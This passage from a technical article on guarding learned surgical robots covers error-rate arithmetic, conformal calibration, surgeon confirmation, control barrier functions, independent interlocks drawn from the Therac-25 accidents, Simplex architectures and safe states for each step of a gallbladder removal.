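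Errors about an instrument's position may already have harmed patients. Johnson & Johnson's TruDi Navigation System, which ear, nose and throat surgeons use to navigate, includes a machine-learning algorithm. The Week's *AI surgical tools might be injuring patients* summarises a Reuters investigation, which found unconfirmed reports to the FDA of at least 100 malfunctions and adverse events linked to TruDi's AI. Many of the reports allege that the AI misinformed surgeons about where their instruments were inside patients' heads. The alleged injuries include a punctured skull base and two strokes. Reuters cautions that such reports are not intended to determine causes, so the AI's role is unclear. Even so, a manufacturer should check whether a position it treats as measured has passed through a learned component.

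### Two thousand wrong cuts in a million

Suppose the guard takes the wrong structure for the duct once in 500 procedures, and its whitelist is flawless. In a million procedures it will permit this many wrong cuts:

`1,000,000 ÷ 500 = 2,000`

At the injury rates above, surgeons would injure the main bile duct 3,000 to 7,000 times in a million operations. A guard could therefore match human performance and still be far from the one-in-a-million target set earlier for out-of-order cuts. The comparison is rough, because some of those injuries have other causes and some occur in patients whom a robot might never treat.

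Now add a second check that misses 1 in 50 wrong identifications:

`2,000 ÷ 50 = 40`

This holds only if the two checks make their errors independently, and two networks that read the same camera image do not. Suppose that all their errors fall in the one procedure in ten where inflammation is worst. To keep the same averages, the first check must be wrong in 1 in 50 of those procedures and the second in 1 in 5. Even if their errors are otherwise unrelated, the result is ten times higher:

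`1,000,000 × 1/10 × 1/50 × 1/5 = 400`

If both networks also learned from the same recordings, the second might miss half of the first one's errors, which would leave 1,000 wrong cuts. The manufacturer therefore has to test the second check on cases the first got wrong.

### A different sensor

Using a sensor that responds to a different signal can make the errors less alike. Surgeons can inject a dye that the liver passes into the bile. The dye glows under near-infrared light, which makes the bile ducts stand out. They can also inject a contrast agent and take an X-ray that shows how the ducts join. Both methods follow the bile, so they should fail in different cases from a network that judges how tissue looks in ordinary light.

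The glow and the ordinary camera image can still fail together. Thick, inflamed tissue can hide both the glow and the duct, and a dirty lens spoils both images if they come through the same endoscope. For the X-ray, the surgeon usually makes a small opening in the tube to inject the contrast agent, so the check requires cutting into a tube whose identity is still uncertain. This is much less harmful than cutting the main bile duct in two, but the guard must still treat it as dangerous.

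### Refusing when uncertain

The guard can also refuse to act on an uncertain answer. Conformal prediction can set the cut-off for uncertainty so that the error rate stays below a stated limit. It needs calibration cases with known answers that were not used to train the network.

For example, the experts judged the critical view inadequate in 495 of the competition's training videos. An engineer runs the network on these and ranks its scores from lowest to highest. For an error rate of 10%, the threshold is the score at this position:

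`(495 + 1) × 0.9 = 446.4, rounded up to 447`

During an operation, the system confirms the view only if the score is above the threshold, and otherwise asks the surgeon to check. A new case with an inadequate view is equally likely to take any of 496 places in the ranking, 49 of which are above the threshold, so the chance that the system wrongly confirms it is just under 10%.

The calculation assumes that new cases are exchangeable with the calibration cases, meaning that mixing up their order would make no statistical difference. This assumption fails at a hospital with different cameras or sicker patients. The 10% is also an average, so the rate can be much higher in some kinds of case.

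Xiang and colleagues demonstrated this on the competition's 300 test videos. Standard calibration falsely confirmed 25 of 238 inadequate views, close to the intended 10%. But among the 39 disputed videos, where one of the three raters considered the view adequate, it falsely confirmed 8, or 21%, compared with 9% of the other inadequate videos.

Xiang and colleagues argue that as recognition improves, more of the permitted errors fall on videos that experts dispute. Among inadequate views, a network that has learned what experts look for gives the highest scores to those that some experts would accept, so these views use up most of the permitted errors. They prove this for an idealised panel of raters, but their practical evidence is weaker. Across 11 versions of the software, higher accuracy tended to go with more errors on disputed videos, but the uncertainty range included no relationship.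 On the test set, however, the less accurate of two versions made more of these errors.

The remedy is a stricter threshold that must keep the error rate below 10% overall, for disputed videos, within the larger groups of equipment vendors and countries, and for confirmations that come too early. This reduced false confirmations of disputed videos from 8 to 2. However, it also reduced the share of adequate views confirmed on time from 35% to 10%, so a guard that relied on the system would call the surgeon in nine out of ten cases where the view was adequate.

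The system rarely confirmed that a view was adequate, and 7 of its 15 confirmations were wrong. The 10% limit applies to the share of inadequate views that the system confirms, not to the share of confirmations that are wrong. The latter also depends on how common adequate views are, and only 21% of the test videos had one.

Lower error rates require more calibration cases. For an error limit α and an accepted chance δ that the calibration itself fails, Xiang and colleagues show that the number of cases n must satisfy:

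`(1 − α)ⁿ ≤ δ`

With δ at 10%, a limit of 1 in 50 requires at least 114 disputed videos with no false confirmations among them. The competition's training set had 135, which is just enough. The limit of 1 in 5,000 from the earlier reliability example requires about 11,500. Roughly one training video in five was disputed, so experts would have to rate about 60,000 videos to find that many.

### Asking the surgeon

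When the guard refuses, the surgeon decides. The surgeon can also routinely confirm the tubes before the first clip. This is simple to build, but the surgeon may agree without looking carefully. Xiang and colleagues warn of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion, and of alarm fatigue if the system keeps displaying "not yet". A surgeon who has correctly pressed "yes" in a hundred operations to confirm that the highlighted tube is the cystic duct will probably press it again. If surgeons catch 49 of every 50 wrong identifications, 40 wrong cuts remain in a million procedures, but if they catch only half, 1,000 remain.

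The surgeon sees the same camera picture, and misperceiving that picture causes most bile duct injuries. The surgeon's confirmation is therefore most useful when the surgeon has dissected the tissue and followed the tubes from several angles, as in the critical view. A surgeon who joins only when the robot requests confirmation has much less information to judge from.

The surgeon should mark the duct and the artery on the image before the network's answer appears, which can reduce the bias. The guard should accept the identities only if the surgeon's marks match the network's answer. If they disagree, the identity stays "unknown" until the surgeon dissects further or uses another method, such as the X-ray. The guard should prompt the surgeon once before the first clip and again only if the tissue has moved, since prompting before each of the six clips and two cuts would encourage the surgeon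 to answer without thinking.

A manufacturer can measure how often surgeons agree too readily by presenting the wrong tube as the duct, without warning, in simulated operations and counting how many surgeons accept it. The measured rate should replace the assumed 1 in 50 in the calculation.

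## Limiting motion and force within a permitted step

The guard permits the command "cut the duct" once three clips are on the duct and the surgeon has confirmed which tube is which. The robot can still injure the patient while carrying it out. The scissors may arrive too fast, pull on the duct until it tears, or touch the main bile duct on the way. The guard's lower level therefore checks the motion itself many times a second throughout the step.

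### Fixed limits and stopping distance

The simplest limits are a maximum speed, a maximum force and a box that the instrument tip may not leave. The guard checks each one by comparing two numbers. But each limit is the same everywhere, and a speed that is harmless in open space is too fast 2 mm from an artery. The guard already tracks the step in progress, so it can use different limits for each step.

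A limit on position also has to allow for the distance the tool covers after the guard decides to stop it. Suppose the tool moves at 20 mm/s, 50 ms pass before the brakes act, and they slow it by 400 mm/s every second. The tool first travels at full speed during the delay, then covers a braking distance of v² ÷ 2a:

`20 × 0.05 = 1.0 mm`

`20² ÷ (2 × 400) = 0.5 mm`

The boundary must therefore lie at least 1.5 mm from the tissue, plus an allowance for sensing error and tissue movement. If the measured distance can be off by 1 mm and the vessel can move 2 mm, the total is 4.5 mm, which is a large margin next to a cystic duct. Slowing to 10 mm/s reduces the stopping distance from 1.5 mm to about 0.6 mm.

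The guard has to make this check at every position setpoint. SRT-H's low-level policy generates about two seconds of motion at a time, so if the guard checked only once per batch, a tool moving at 20 mm/s would travel about 40 mm between checks.

Force limits need a similar allowance. If the tissue pushes back with 0.5 newtons for each millimetre of stretch, the extra 1.5 mm adds 0.75 N, so a guard with a 3 N limit has to react at 2.25 N. Scarred tissue might add 2 N per millimetre. The overshoot alone would then reach 3 N, and the robot would have to slow down before it touched anything. (These stiffnesses are invented, and a manufacturer would have to measure real ones.)

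### Virtual fixtures

A virtual fixture is a boundary or path that exists only in the robot's software. *Dynamic Virtual Fixture Generation Based on Intra-Operative 3D Image Feedback* credits the term to Rosenberg and compares the idea to drawing a straight line with a ruler. Guidance fixtures keep the tool on a path, and forbidden-region fixtures keep it out of an area. *A Systematic Review on Haptic Feedback in Medical Robotics* lists uses in bone drilling, eye surgery and steering catheters through blood vessels.

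*A Force-Feedback Methodology for Teleoperated Suturing Task in Robotic-Assisted Minimally Invasive Surgery* describes two ways to enforce a fixture. The controller can push back on the surgeon's hand through the console, or it can cancel the command to enter the restricted region. The resistance acts like a spring that stiffens as the tool goes deeper, but a surgeon who pushes hard enough can still get through.

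Chen, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *Toward a framework integrating augmented reality and virtual fixtures*, measured how much resistance from force feedback helps an operator avoid collisions. Ten people used a da Vinci to remove imitation lymph nodes from around an artificial blood vessel. Two versions of the feedback reduced collisions with the vessel by 21% and 48%, so more than half still happened. With a learned planner, nobody is holding the controls to feel the resistance, so the guard has to cancel or change the command.

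Fixtures also have to suit the current step. The scissors must stay away from the cystic duct while the arm brings them in, but must touch it to cut. Hagmann, Hellings-Kuß and colleagues (2021), in *A Digital Twin Approach for Contextual Assistance for Surgeons*, note that software has difficulty working out the context during a real operation, and they built their fixtures for training exercises, where they could model the task accurately. Working out the context is easier for a guard with a transition table, because it has already recorded the current step and can switch on the matching fixture.

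*Safety-Ensured Control Framework for Robotic Endoscopic Task Automation* (Kim, Iturrate and colleagues, 2025) argues that virtual fixtures usually switch on their constraint abruptly, which can jerk the tool and damage tissue, and that the approach lacks formal guarantees. The risk from abrupt switching is a good reason to slow the tool gradually as it approaches the boundary. The claim about guarantees is too broad, because researchers have proved at least one fixture algorithm safe under stated assumptions.

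### The barrier condition

A control barrier function keeps the tool in a safe region, away from a vessel. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan et al., 2019) traces the idea to the 1940s, when Nagumo studied what keeps a moving system inside a region. Let h be a smooth function of the tool's position that is positive inside the safe region, zero on its boundary and negative outside. Under Nagumo's theorem, the tool stays inside exactly when h is not falling at the boundary. Because this condition applies only at the boundary, the tool could arrive there at full speed and need to stop instantly. Some later methods required h never to fall anywhere, which would prevent the tool from approaching the vessel at all.

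The modern condition lies between the two. It lets h fall, but no faster than a multiple γ of its present value:

`dh/dt ≥ −γh`

To see why this is enough, multiply h by e^(γt) and differentiate:

`d/dt (h·e^(γt)) = (dh/dt + γh)·e^(γt) ≥ 0`

The product never decreases, so it is always at least its starting value h(0). Dividing by e^(γt) gives:

`h(t) ≥ h(0)·e^(−γt)`

The right-hand side shrinks towards zero but never gets there. A tool that starts inside the safe region therefore stays inside.

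Now take a tool moving straight towards a vessel. Let h be its distance in millimetres from the boundary, and u its speed towards the vessel. Then dh/dt is −u, and the condition becomes:

`u ≤ γh`

With γ at 2 per second, the permitted speed falls steadily as the tool gets closer. If the planner asks for 8 mm/s throughout, the robot does the following:

| Distance to boundary | Fastest permitted approach | Actual approach |
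|---|---|---|
| 10 mm | 20 mm/s | 8 mm/s |
| 5 mm | 10 mm/s | 8 mm/s |
| 1 mm | 2 mm/s | 2 mm/s |
| 0 mm | 0 mm/s | 0 mm/s |

The last column is the solution of a small optimisation. At each instant, the controller finds the speed u closest to the planned speed that still meets the condition:

`minimise (u − u_planned)² subject to u ≤ γh`

In three dimensions, the controller does the same with a velocity, and for one boundary it removes only the excess motion towards the vessel. If the planner commands 20 mm/s towards the vessel and 10 mm/s sideways when the tool is 4 mm from the boundary, the robot moves at 8 mm/s towards the vessel and 10 mm/s sideways. This optimisation is a quadratic program, which a computer can solve in milliseconds.

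Changing a motion can cause problems in surgery. If the controller deflects the scissors on their way to the duct, they may no longer be between the second and third clips, so the guard has to check the position of the blades again before they close. Outside the safe region, where h is negative, the condition requires h to rise. Ames and colleagues consider this an advantage because the controller then drives the system back after a disturbance. But if the jaws have already closed on tissue, backing away could tear it.

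### Choosing γ

A larger γ lets the robot work faster near tissue but leaves less room for error. At γ = 20, the tool in the stopping-distance example keeps its full speed of 20 mm/s until it is 1 mm from the boundary, and it covers that last millimetre during the 50 ms delay. At γ = 2, it starts to slow at 10 mm, so it covers about a tenth of the remaining distance during the same delay.

If the barrier works, the tool moves so slowly near the boundary that it can stop within about 0.1 mm at 2 mm/s. A manufacturer might then want to draw the boundary closer to the tissue. But a separate emergency stop that covers for a failed barrier controller would still need the full 1.5 mm, because the tool might reach the boundary at full speed.

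The derivation also assumes that the robot moves at the speed the controller chooses, but a real arm takes time to reach that speed. Kim, Iturrate and colleagues worked on cutting out early tumours in the digestive tract with a flexible robot whose mechanics are hard to model. Their method avoids modelling the mechanics by relying on the robot's own velocity controller. This controller must remove speed errors at a faster rate than γ, and the tool must not start too close to the boundary with a large speed error. They tested the method in simulation.

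*Safe Uncertainty-Aware Learning of Robotic Suturing* (2025) uses the same approach, and also relies on the velocity controller, to keep a robot from pulling the needle hard enough to tear tissue. The barrier encloses an egg-shaped region that the tip may not leave once a stitch has begun. This restricts force only indirectly, by limiting how far the robot can pull, so it protects the tissue only if the tissue is about as stiff as the engineers expected.

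### SSP, a barrier around a learned surgical policy

*SSP* (Safety-guaranteed Surgical Policy; Hu, Guan and colleagues, 2026) puts a barrier controller between a learned policy and a da Vinci Research Kit. Calculating how fast h will change requires a model of how the instrument tip responds to a command. Hu and colleagues learned this model from 100 demonstrations per task, using a small neural network that outputs the tip's rate of change (a neural ordinary differential equation). The model covers the tip's position and orientation but not the tissue.

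The controller enforces two constraints. The spatial constraint keeps the tip out of a no-go zone, which is a sphere or a cylinder. For a sphere with centre c and radius r, the barrier function is:

`b(x) = ‖x − c‖² − r²`

The behavioural constraint keeps the robot within a distance d of some state in the demonstrations, since the learned model may be badly wrong farther away. Hu and colleagues set d to 0.5 without giving a unit. If the unit is metres, d is longer than the 0.35 m straight path in one of their tests, and the constraint would rarely restrict the robot's motion.

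They also measured the model's largest prediction errors and included them in the condition. The controller chooses a motion that is safe even if the true position and rate of change differ from the model's predictions by up to those amounts.

Hu and colleagues simulated four tasks: reaching a needle, picking it up, retrieving gauze and moving a block between pegs. They tested each task with both shapes of no-go zone and three kinds of policy for generating motion, running each combination 60 times. For each kind of policy, the table gives averages over the eight combinations of task and zone shape. A clean success means the robot finished the task without entering the zone.

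| Policy | Collisions, without → with controller | Clean successes, without → with controller |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 69% → 0% | 24% → 77% |
| Imitation learning | 87% → 7% | 10% → 41% |
| Hand-written path follower | 87% → 3% | 6% → 68% |

This is a large improvement, but collisions remained in 9 of the 24 combinations, at rates of up to 18%. The policy trained by imitation, as SRT-H is, did worst. When it picked up a needle near the cylinder, the controller cut collisions from 100% to 5%, but the robot succeeded cleanly in only 12% of runs. A controller that only keeps the tool away from the zone can leave it in a position from which the policy hasn't learned to continue.

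The paper's column for success regardless of collisions appears to contain errors. With the controller on, it repeats the figures for the policy alone, and in three combinations it is lower than the rate of success without collisions, which is impossible.

In physical tests, the zone lay between the robot and its target. The reinforcement-learning policy entered it in all ten trials on its own and in none of the ten with the controller. With so few trials, the true rate of entry with the controller could still be as high as about one in four, at 95% confidence. On a model lung, the controller also steered a cut around a zone representing blood vessels and then returned the tool to its path.

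When Hu and colleagues raised γ from 5 to 25, the robot's average safety margin in a path-following test fell from 99 mm to 48 mm. They warn that at high values of γ, delays and model errors can make the robot violate the constraint.

### What the guarantee in SSP assumes

Hu and colleagues prove that a robot that starts outside the no-go zone stays outside, provided that the learned model's real error never exceeds the bound. But the bound is the largest error they observed, and the next operation could produce a larger one. Their proof relies on the behavioural constraint to keep the error within the bound, but staying near the demonstrations only makes large errors less likely and doesn't limit their size. Collisions occurred in some runs, so at least one of the proof's assumptions must have failed in those runs.

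The errors also depended heavily on which policy was used. With the controller on, the largest error in the predicted rate of change was about 9 to 185 times greater for the path follower than for the reinforcement-learning policy, depending on the task and zone. A manufacturer that retrained the planner would therefore have to measure the bound again, which weakens one of the main advantages of a separate guard.

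The constraint covers only the instrument's tip, so the shaft could press on a vessel while b stayed positive. Hu and colleagues also placed every zone by hand and kept the zones still. They leave detecting zones from camera images to future work.

### Safe training compared with a run-time check

A research group in Milan has tried to build the limits into the policy. Their method, described in *Learn From Safe Experience* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2024; abstract in *Making RL safer by first learning what is a safe situation*), first learns the shape of the constraints. During training, it replaces each unsafe action with one that runs along the surface of the constraint, and the policy learns from these corrected actions. On three tasks that resembled cutting and removing damaged tissue, the method broke the constraints less often and completed the tasks more often than five other methods.

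One of those alternatives was to subtract reward for each violation. *A Reinforcement Learning Framework for Safety-Aware Haptic Shared Control in Surgical Robotics* (2026) explains that such penalties make safety a soft objective, so a policy can commit a violation if it earns enough reward elsewhere. The Milan correction avoids that tradeoff in the training data.

The Milan method uses much the same geometry as SSP, since both remove motion into the forbidden area. SSP corrects every command while the robot is operating, whereas the Milan policy has learned to need fewer corrections, though an unfamiliar scene can still lead it to an unsafe action. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Formal Verification for Tissue Retraction* (2021) adds a check of the trained network. The two approaches work well together, because a planner that rarely heads for the boundary gives SSP fewer chances to fail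 and gets stuck less often.

### A boundary in the wrong place

All of these methods require the vessel's position in the robot's coordinates. Registration aligns a map of the anatomy with those coordinates. If it is off by 2 mm in the wrong direction, a boundary meant to lie 1.5 mm outside the vessel lies 0.5 mm inside it. The barrier controller will let the tool go that far while h stays positive, so the log will contain no violation. The displacement caused by an error in angle grows with distance, and an error of 2 degrees displaces a point 100 mm away by 3.5 mm. *SlicerROS2* (2025), which describes software linking medical images to robots, gives no detailed results for its virtual fixture example because they would partly reflect the accuracy of the registration.

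Soft tissue is harder to protect with a fixed boundary because it changes shape. According to *Dynamic Virtual Fixture Generation Based on Intra-Operative 3D Image Feedback*, engineers often build fixtures from scans taken before the operation. Such scans suit bone, and *Real-time active constraint generation and enforcement for surgical tools* describes optical trackers that can follow a knee as it bends. But the cystic duct stretches and shifts whenever the left arm pulls on the gallbladder, so the guard needs a new boundary from images taken during the operation. If the guard updates the boundary five times a second and the tissue moves at 10 mm/s, the boundary can be off by 2 mm. When the grasper loses its grip on the gallbladder, the guard should discard both the old boundary and its identification of the tubes.

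A misidentified tube defeats the boundary altogether, because the guard then protects the wrong duct.

### When no motion is permitted

The optimisation may have no solution. Suppose the tool is between two no-go zones, with the artery's boundary 1 mm ahead and the main bile duct's 0.5 mm behind, and γ is 2. The patient breathes, and the artery moves towards the tool at 5 mm/s. To satisfy the first condition, the tool must retreat at 3 mm/s or more:

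`5 − (2 × 1) = 3 mm/s`

The second condition lets it retreat at no more than 1 mm/s:

`2 × 0.5 = 1 mm/s`

No speed along this line satisfies both, although the tool is still outside both zones and could easily satisfy either condition on its own.

Limits on the robot's own movement can cause the same problem. In a test by Yang and He (2026) on drones with limited acceleration, reported in *Joint-Feasibility Margin Feedback for Bounded-Input Second-Order Control Barrier Functions*, an ordinary barrier controller chose a motion that was safe at the time but led to a state where two constraints could each be satisfied alone but not together. Their controller evaluates nine candidate motions one step ahead and favors those that leave room to satisfy the constraints together at the next step. An engineer therefore can't approve boundaries one at a time. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters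 for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (2026) makes the same point about testing barriers separately.

A common fix is to add slack, which lets the controller violate a constraint for a penalty. The controller can then always find a solution, but *Universal Barrier Functions for Safety and Stability of Constrained Nonlinear Systems* (2025) points out that the solution may be unsafe. In surgery, slack is acceptable for preferences such as following the planned path, but not for a constraint that protects an artery wall, so engineers have to decide in advance which constraints the controller may violate.

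If the remaining constraints still conflict, the robot needs an escape movement that engineers have chosen and tested for that step, such as withdrawing along the instrument's axis with the jaws open. Freezing the arm will not help. In the example, the artery's wall is 2.5 mm from the tool (1 mm to the boundary and 1.5 mm beyond it) and will reach the tool in half a second, and a surgeon is unlikely to take over that quickly.

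## An independent interlock, and what it does when it refuses a command

The transition table and the motion limits protect the patient only while the guard is running and can act on the robot. If the guard shares a computer with the planner, one crash can disable both, so the guard needs to be independent of the components it checks. Its decisions have to reach an interlock that can block the blades or the arm. Engineers also have to plan what the robot does after a refusal, because stopping the arm with a clip half closed may hurt the patient.

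### The Therac-25

The Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that Atomic Energy of Canada Limited sold in the 1980s, is the standard example of what can happen without an independent interlock. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs the machine's history from lawsuits and government records.

The machine treated tumours with electrons or X-rays. X-ray treatment needed a beam current about 100 times as strong, because a filter absorbed much of the output. A turntable rotated the filter into the beam's path. If the strong beam ran with the filter out of position, the patient received a massive overdose.

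On the earlier Therac-20, independent circuits and mechanical interlocks guarded against such errors. AECL left many of them off the Therac-25 and relied on software to check the turntable. One programmer had developed that software, partly from routines for an older machine. AECL's 1983 safety analysis left out programming errors. In it, AECL put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at 10⁻¹¹, without justifying the figure.

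Hospitals installed eleven of the machines. Between June 1985 and January 1987, six patients received massive overdoses, and some of them died. In the first case, the hospital's physicist estimated that the patient had received one or two doses of 15,000 to 20,000 rads, compared with about 200 in a typical treatment.

The Therac-20 contained the same software error that Leveson and Turner link to the Therac-25 deaths at a hospital in Tyler, Texas. Its hardware interlocks kept the error from injuring anyone. The two machines differed in other ways, but this is unusually direct evidence for interlocks that still work when the software is wrong.

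After the second overdose, AECL suspected a faulty switch on the turntable but could not reproduce the fault. It redesigned the switch arrangement and claimed that safety had improved by at least five orders of magnitude. A consultant and the Canadian regulator both recommended a separate position sensor, independent of the computer. AECL did not install one at the time, and four more overdoses followed.

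In February 1987 the FDA declared the machine defective and called for a hardware interlock on the turntable. The final repairs also included a circuit that shut off the beam after one pulse if it detected an unsafe level of radiation. Leveson and Turner note that this protected against a wide range of hardware and software faults. The circuit measured the dangerous output itself, so it did not need to identify the fault. A surgical guard can do the same by measuring the force on the jaws directly, whatever command the planner has sent.

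Three decades after the Therac-25 accidents, Leveson found in *The Therac-25* that software often controls the hardware backups engineers still use. A relay that switches power to a surgical robot's scissors gives little protection if the planner's computer can close the relay.

### What has to be separate

| Separate part | Shared fault it removes | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Processor | A crash in the planner stops the guard | A second computer, and a link between the two that can fail |
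| Power supply | A voltage drop resets both computers | More parts, each of which can interrupt an operation |
| Sensors | Bile on the lens hides a missing clip from both | Space in a very thin instrument, and a rule for conflicting readings |
| Code | One programming error affects both | Two programs to change whenever someone finds a new hazard |
| Development team | One misunderstanding of the surgery enters both programs | More staff, or less time for each team |
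| Authority to cut motor power | The planner's computer keeps the motors on after a refusal | A false alarm can stop every arm |

Separation in one row does not supply the others. A second processor, for instance, is no protection against a programming error.

A second team is probably the most expensive item, and its benefit is uncertain. *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* summarises an argument by the computer scientist Lui Sha that dividing development resources can raise or lower reliability, depending on the design. Sha considered a simple, reliable core more important than the degree of diversity. On that argument, a manufacturer with a limited budget should spend it on one short, well-checked guard before paying for a second planner.

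According to *Separating Safety and Control Systems to Reduce Complexity*, Canadian regulation requires the safety systems of a nuclear power plant to be completely separate from its control systems. A surgical guard cannot be that separate, because it has to read the planner's commands and often depends on the same endoscope as the planner. The manufacturer can still limit the connection so that the guard accepts only listed commands from the planner.

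### One shared fault in twenty

Suppose the guard has two channels for detecting a missing clip: a switch in the applier and a camera. Each fails to notice the missing clip 1 time in 1,000. If their failures are independent, both fail together this often:

`1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000`

Now suppose that 5% of each channel's failures are common-cause failures, which disable both channels at once. An error in the program that compares their readings would be one example. The probability that both channels fail is the shared part plus the chance that the independent parts coincide:

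`(0.05 × 0.001) + (0.95 × 0.001)² ≈ 0.000051`

That is about 1 in 20,000, or fifty times worse. The shared part accounts for 98% of it, so adding a third channel with the same weakness would leave the figure near 1 in 20,000. Reducing the shared fraction from 5% to 1% would improve it to about 1 in 90,000.

The earlier example allowed the guard 1 miss in 5,000. One channel falls short of that, but the pair meets it if the fraction of failures they share stays below a limit just under one fifth. That fraction is hard to estimate because shared failures are so rare that a test programme may never produce one, and engineers can only include causes they have thought of.

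AECL may have made this mistake. Leveson and Turner suggest that its claim of five orders of magnitude came from multiplying the switch's failure probability by those of the other interlocks, which left the software out of the calculation. They recommend treating software as a single component when designing against single failures.

*Synergistic Simplex* (2026) warns that ordinary redundancy remains vulnerable to correlated faults and design faults, which are common in learned components. It recommends using different algorithms or different kinds of sensor.

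### The safety chain of the da Vinci Research Kit

The robot in the SRT-H tests already has a circuit that a guard could use. dVRK's *E-Stop*, a page of the research kit's documentation, describes a "safety chain", a loop of wire that runs through an emergency stop button and computer-controlled relays in each controller box. The motors have power only while the loop is unbroken. The devices are in series, so any one of them can cut the power, and restoring it requires all of them to be closed. A guard with its own relay in the loop could therefore stop the robot even if the planner's computer kept sending commands.

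In one generation of controller boxes, an extension cable connected backwards bypasses some of the interlock's relays, so opening them doesn't cut power to the motors. The robot would presumably run as usual, and nobody would notice the fault until the interlock had to stop the robot. The team should open each relay in turn before an operation and check that the motors lose power.

A part shared by the control board and the safety chain is less dangerous if its failure turns the motors off. dVRK's *Components* shows one 12-volt supply feeding both, while a separate 48-volt supply powers the motors. If the 12-volt supply fails, the safety chain loses the current that keeps the motor power on.

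*dVRK-Si* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a version for newer da Vinci arms, in which the controller turns off every motor driver if the motor voltage is too low, communication with the arm fails, or a watchdog times out. A watchdog is a timer that a working program has to keep resetting, so it runs out if the program freezes. These checks detect a broken robot but not a healthy one about to cut an unclipped artery, which is the reason to give the guard its own relay.

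Cutting the power has side effects, however. On these arms, only the first three of seven joints have brakes. The jaws have none, so a grasper would probably lose its grip on the gallbladder. The chain also cuts power to all connected boxes, including the one for the left arm. A manufacturer should keep the full power cut as a last resort and add a smaller interlock that cuts power only to the motor that closes the scissors, so that the scissors can't cut but the other arm keeps its hold.

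### Simplex and its aviation standard

The Simplex architecture uses a second, simpler controller as its backup instead of a power cut, which is cruder. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes its three parts: a high-performance controller that nobody can fully trust, a safe controller, and a monitor that switches control between them. Engineers have to design the switching rule for each application.

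The safe controller does not have to do the learned controller's job. Zheng and colleagues describe Simplex as separating capability from authority, in that the learned controller proposes actions but its power to carry them out depends on the monitor. In the running example, the safe controller must be able to hold still, open the jaws and withdraw, but it never has to place a clip.

The quality of the safe controller limits what the planner may do. The monitor has to intervene while the safe controller can still recover, so if the only recovery is to withdraw in a straight line, the scissors may never go anywhere from which a straight withdrawal would hit an organ. Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, ease this restriction for mobile robots by switching between several safe controllers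 according to the situation. Their system protected a controller trained by imitation, as SRT-H was, and stayed safe when they injected faults. Its decisions took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 at worst. Speed is therefore unlikely to be the obstacle in surgery, but designing safe recovery movements for soft tissue is much harder.

ASTM, a standards organisation, adapted Simplex for drones in its standard F3269, first published in 2017. *ASTM F3269*, a paper by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, explains the second edition, which some of them helped to write. That edition adds an "input manager" that checks data before the monitor uses it, and it allows several backups, which it calls recovery functions. The protective parts must meet the assurance level that the untrusted function's job would have required. Applied to surgery, this rule means a guard for the planner would have to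 be as dependable as a certified planner.

The standard also requires a monitor that can detect the untrusted function's misbehaviour and a recovery function that can keep the system safe at every point where the untrusted function operates. If either is missing, the designer has to add it or forbid operation there. By this rule, a robot could not cut the artery automatically unless something could control the bleeding if a clip failed. SRT-H has not demonstrated that it can do this, so the recovery function would have to be a surgeon who is ready at the controls. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior* (2021) allows a person to fill this role.

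Drones often have a simpler safe fallback than surgical robots, because someone still has to finish the operation after a surgical robot stops. In one example from Nagarajan and colleagues, a cargo drone that leaves its permitted area ends its flight before it can reach a populated area.

### Why stopping can cause harm

| Response | Where it suits | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse the command | A step that has not begun | The patient may need that step |
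| Substitute a permitted action | A motion that is slightly too fast | The substitute may be wrong for the scene |
| Hold position | A grasper that must keep its grip | Tissue moves against the instrument |
| Retreat | An empty instrument near a vessel | The arm tears whatever the jaws hold |
| Hand over to the surgeon | A situation without a tested automatic response | The surgeon needs time to take control |

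Refusing a step before it begins is usually the safest response, because it leaves the clips and tubes as they were. Once a step is under way, the interlock no longer has an option that leaves them unchanged.

A half-closed clip neither seals the tube nor comes away cleanly. If the arm freezes, each breath moves the tube against the clip, which may slip or damage the wall. Opening the jaws may drop the clip into the abdomen. Finishing the closure is often best if the clip is on the right tube. But if the guard stopped the arm because it could no longer distinguish the tubes, finishing could crush the main bile duct. The right response therefore depends on both the reason for stopping and the step that was interrupted.

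When an arm is holding tissue under tension, keeping it in a fixed position makes the pull vary as the patient breathes, and a sudden release lets the gallbladder fall back over the tubes. It is better to keep the grip and reduce the pull to a low, steady force. If a vessel is bleeding, the patient loses blood for as long as the robot waits. If a grasper is squeezing the vessel shut, opening its jaws makes the bleeding worse.

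The table below gives a possible safe state for each step. Surgeons would have to correct and test these entries, like the rest of the example, before anyone used them.

| Step in progress | Safe state |
|---|---|
| Grasping the gallbladder | Jaws open if they have not closed; otherwise a gentle grip |
| Holding the gallbladder | Grip kept, pull reduced to a low, steady force |
| Bringing in the applier or scissors | Instrument stopped, then withdrawn along its own axis |
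| Closing a clip, tube confirmed and position correct | Clip fully closed, then jaws open |
| Closing a clip, tube or position in doubt | Jaws held where they are, surgeon called |
| Leaving a closed clip | Jaws fully open before the arm withdraws |
| Going back or changing tools | Right arm still, left arm keeping its grip |
| Closing the scissors, before contact | Blades open, then withdrawn |
| Closing the scissors, after contact | Blades stopped, both arms still, surgeon called |
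| Any step, once a vessel bleeds | Existing grip kept, surgeon in control at once |

"Stop" is a complete response in very few rows. The robot can't remain in the state in the last row without harm to the patient, so that state isn't safe. The guard can only avoid making the bleeding worse until the surgeon takes over.

### Shields before and after the planner's choice

A shield is a guard that prevents a planner from carrying out forbidden actions. Alshiekh and colleagues introduced the method in 2018 for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. They described a shield that gives the planner a list of permitted actions before it chooses, and another that checks the chosen action and replaces it if it is forbidden.

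*Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* (Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner, 2026) describes a common way to compute a shield by treating the problem as a game. The controller chooses an action, and then the environment determines the result. The shield permits an action only if the controller can still stay safe afterwards, whatever the environment does. It interferes as little as possible when it blocks only the actions that would destroy this guarantee.

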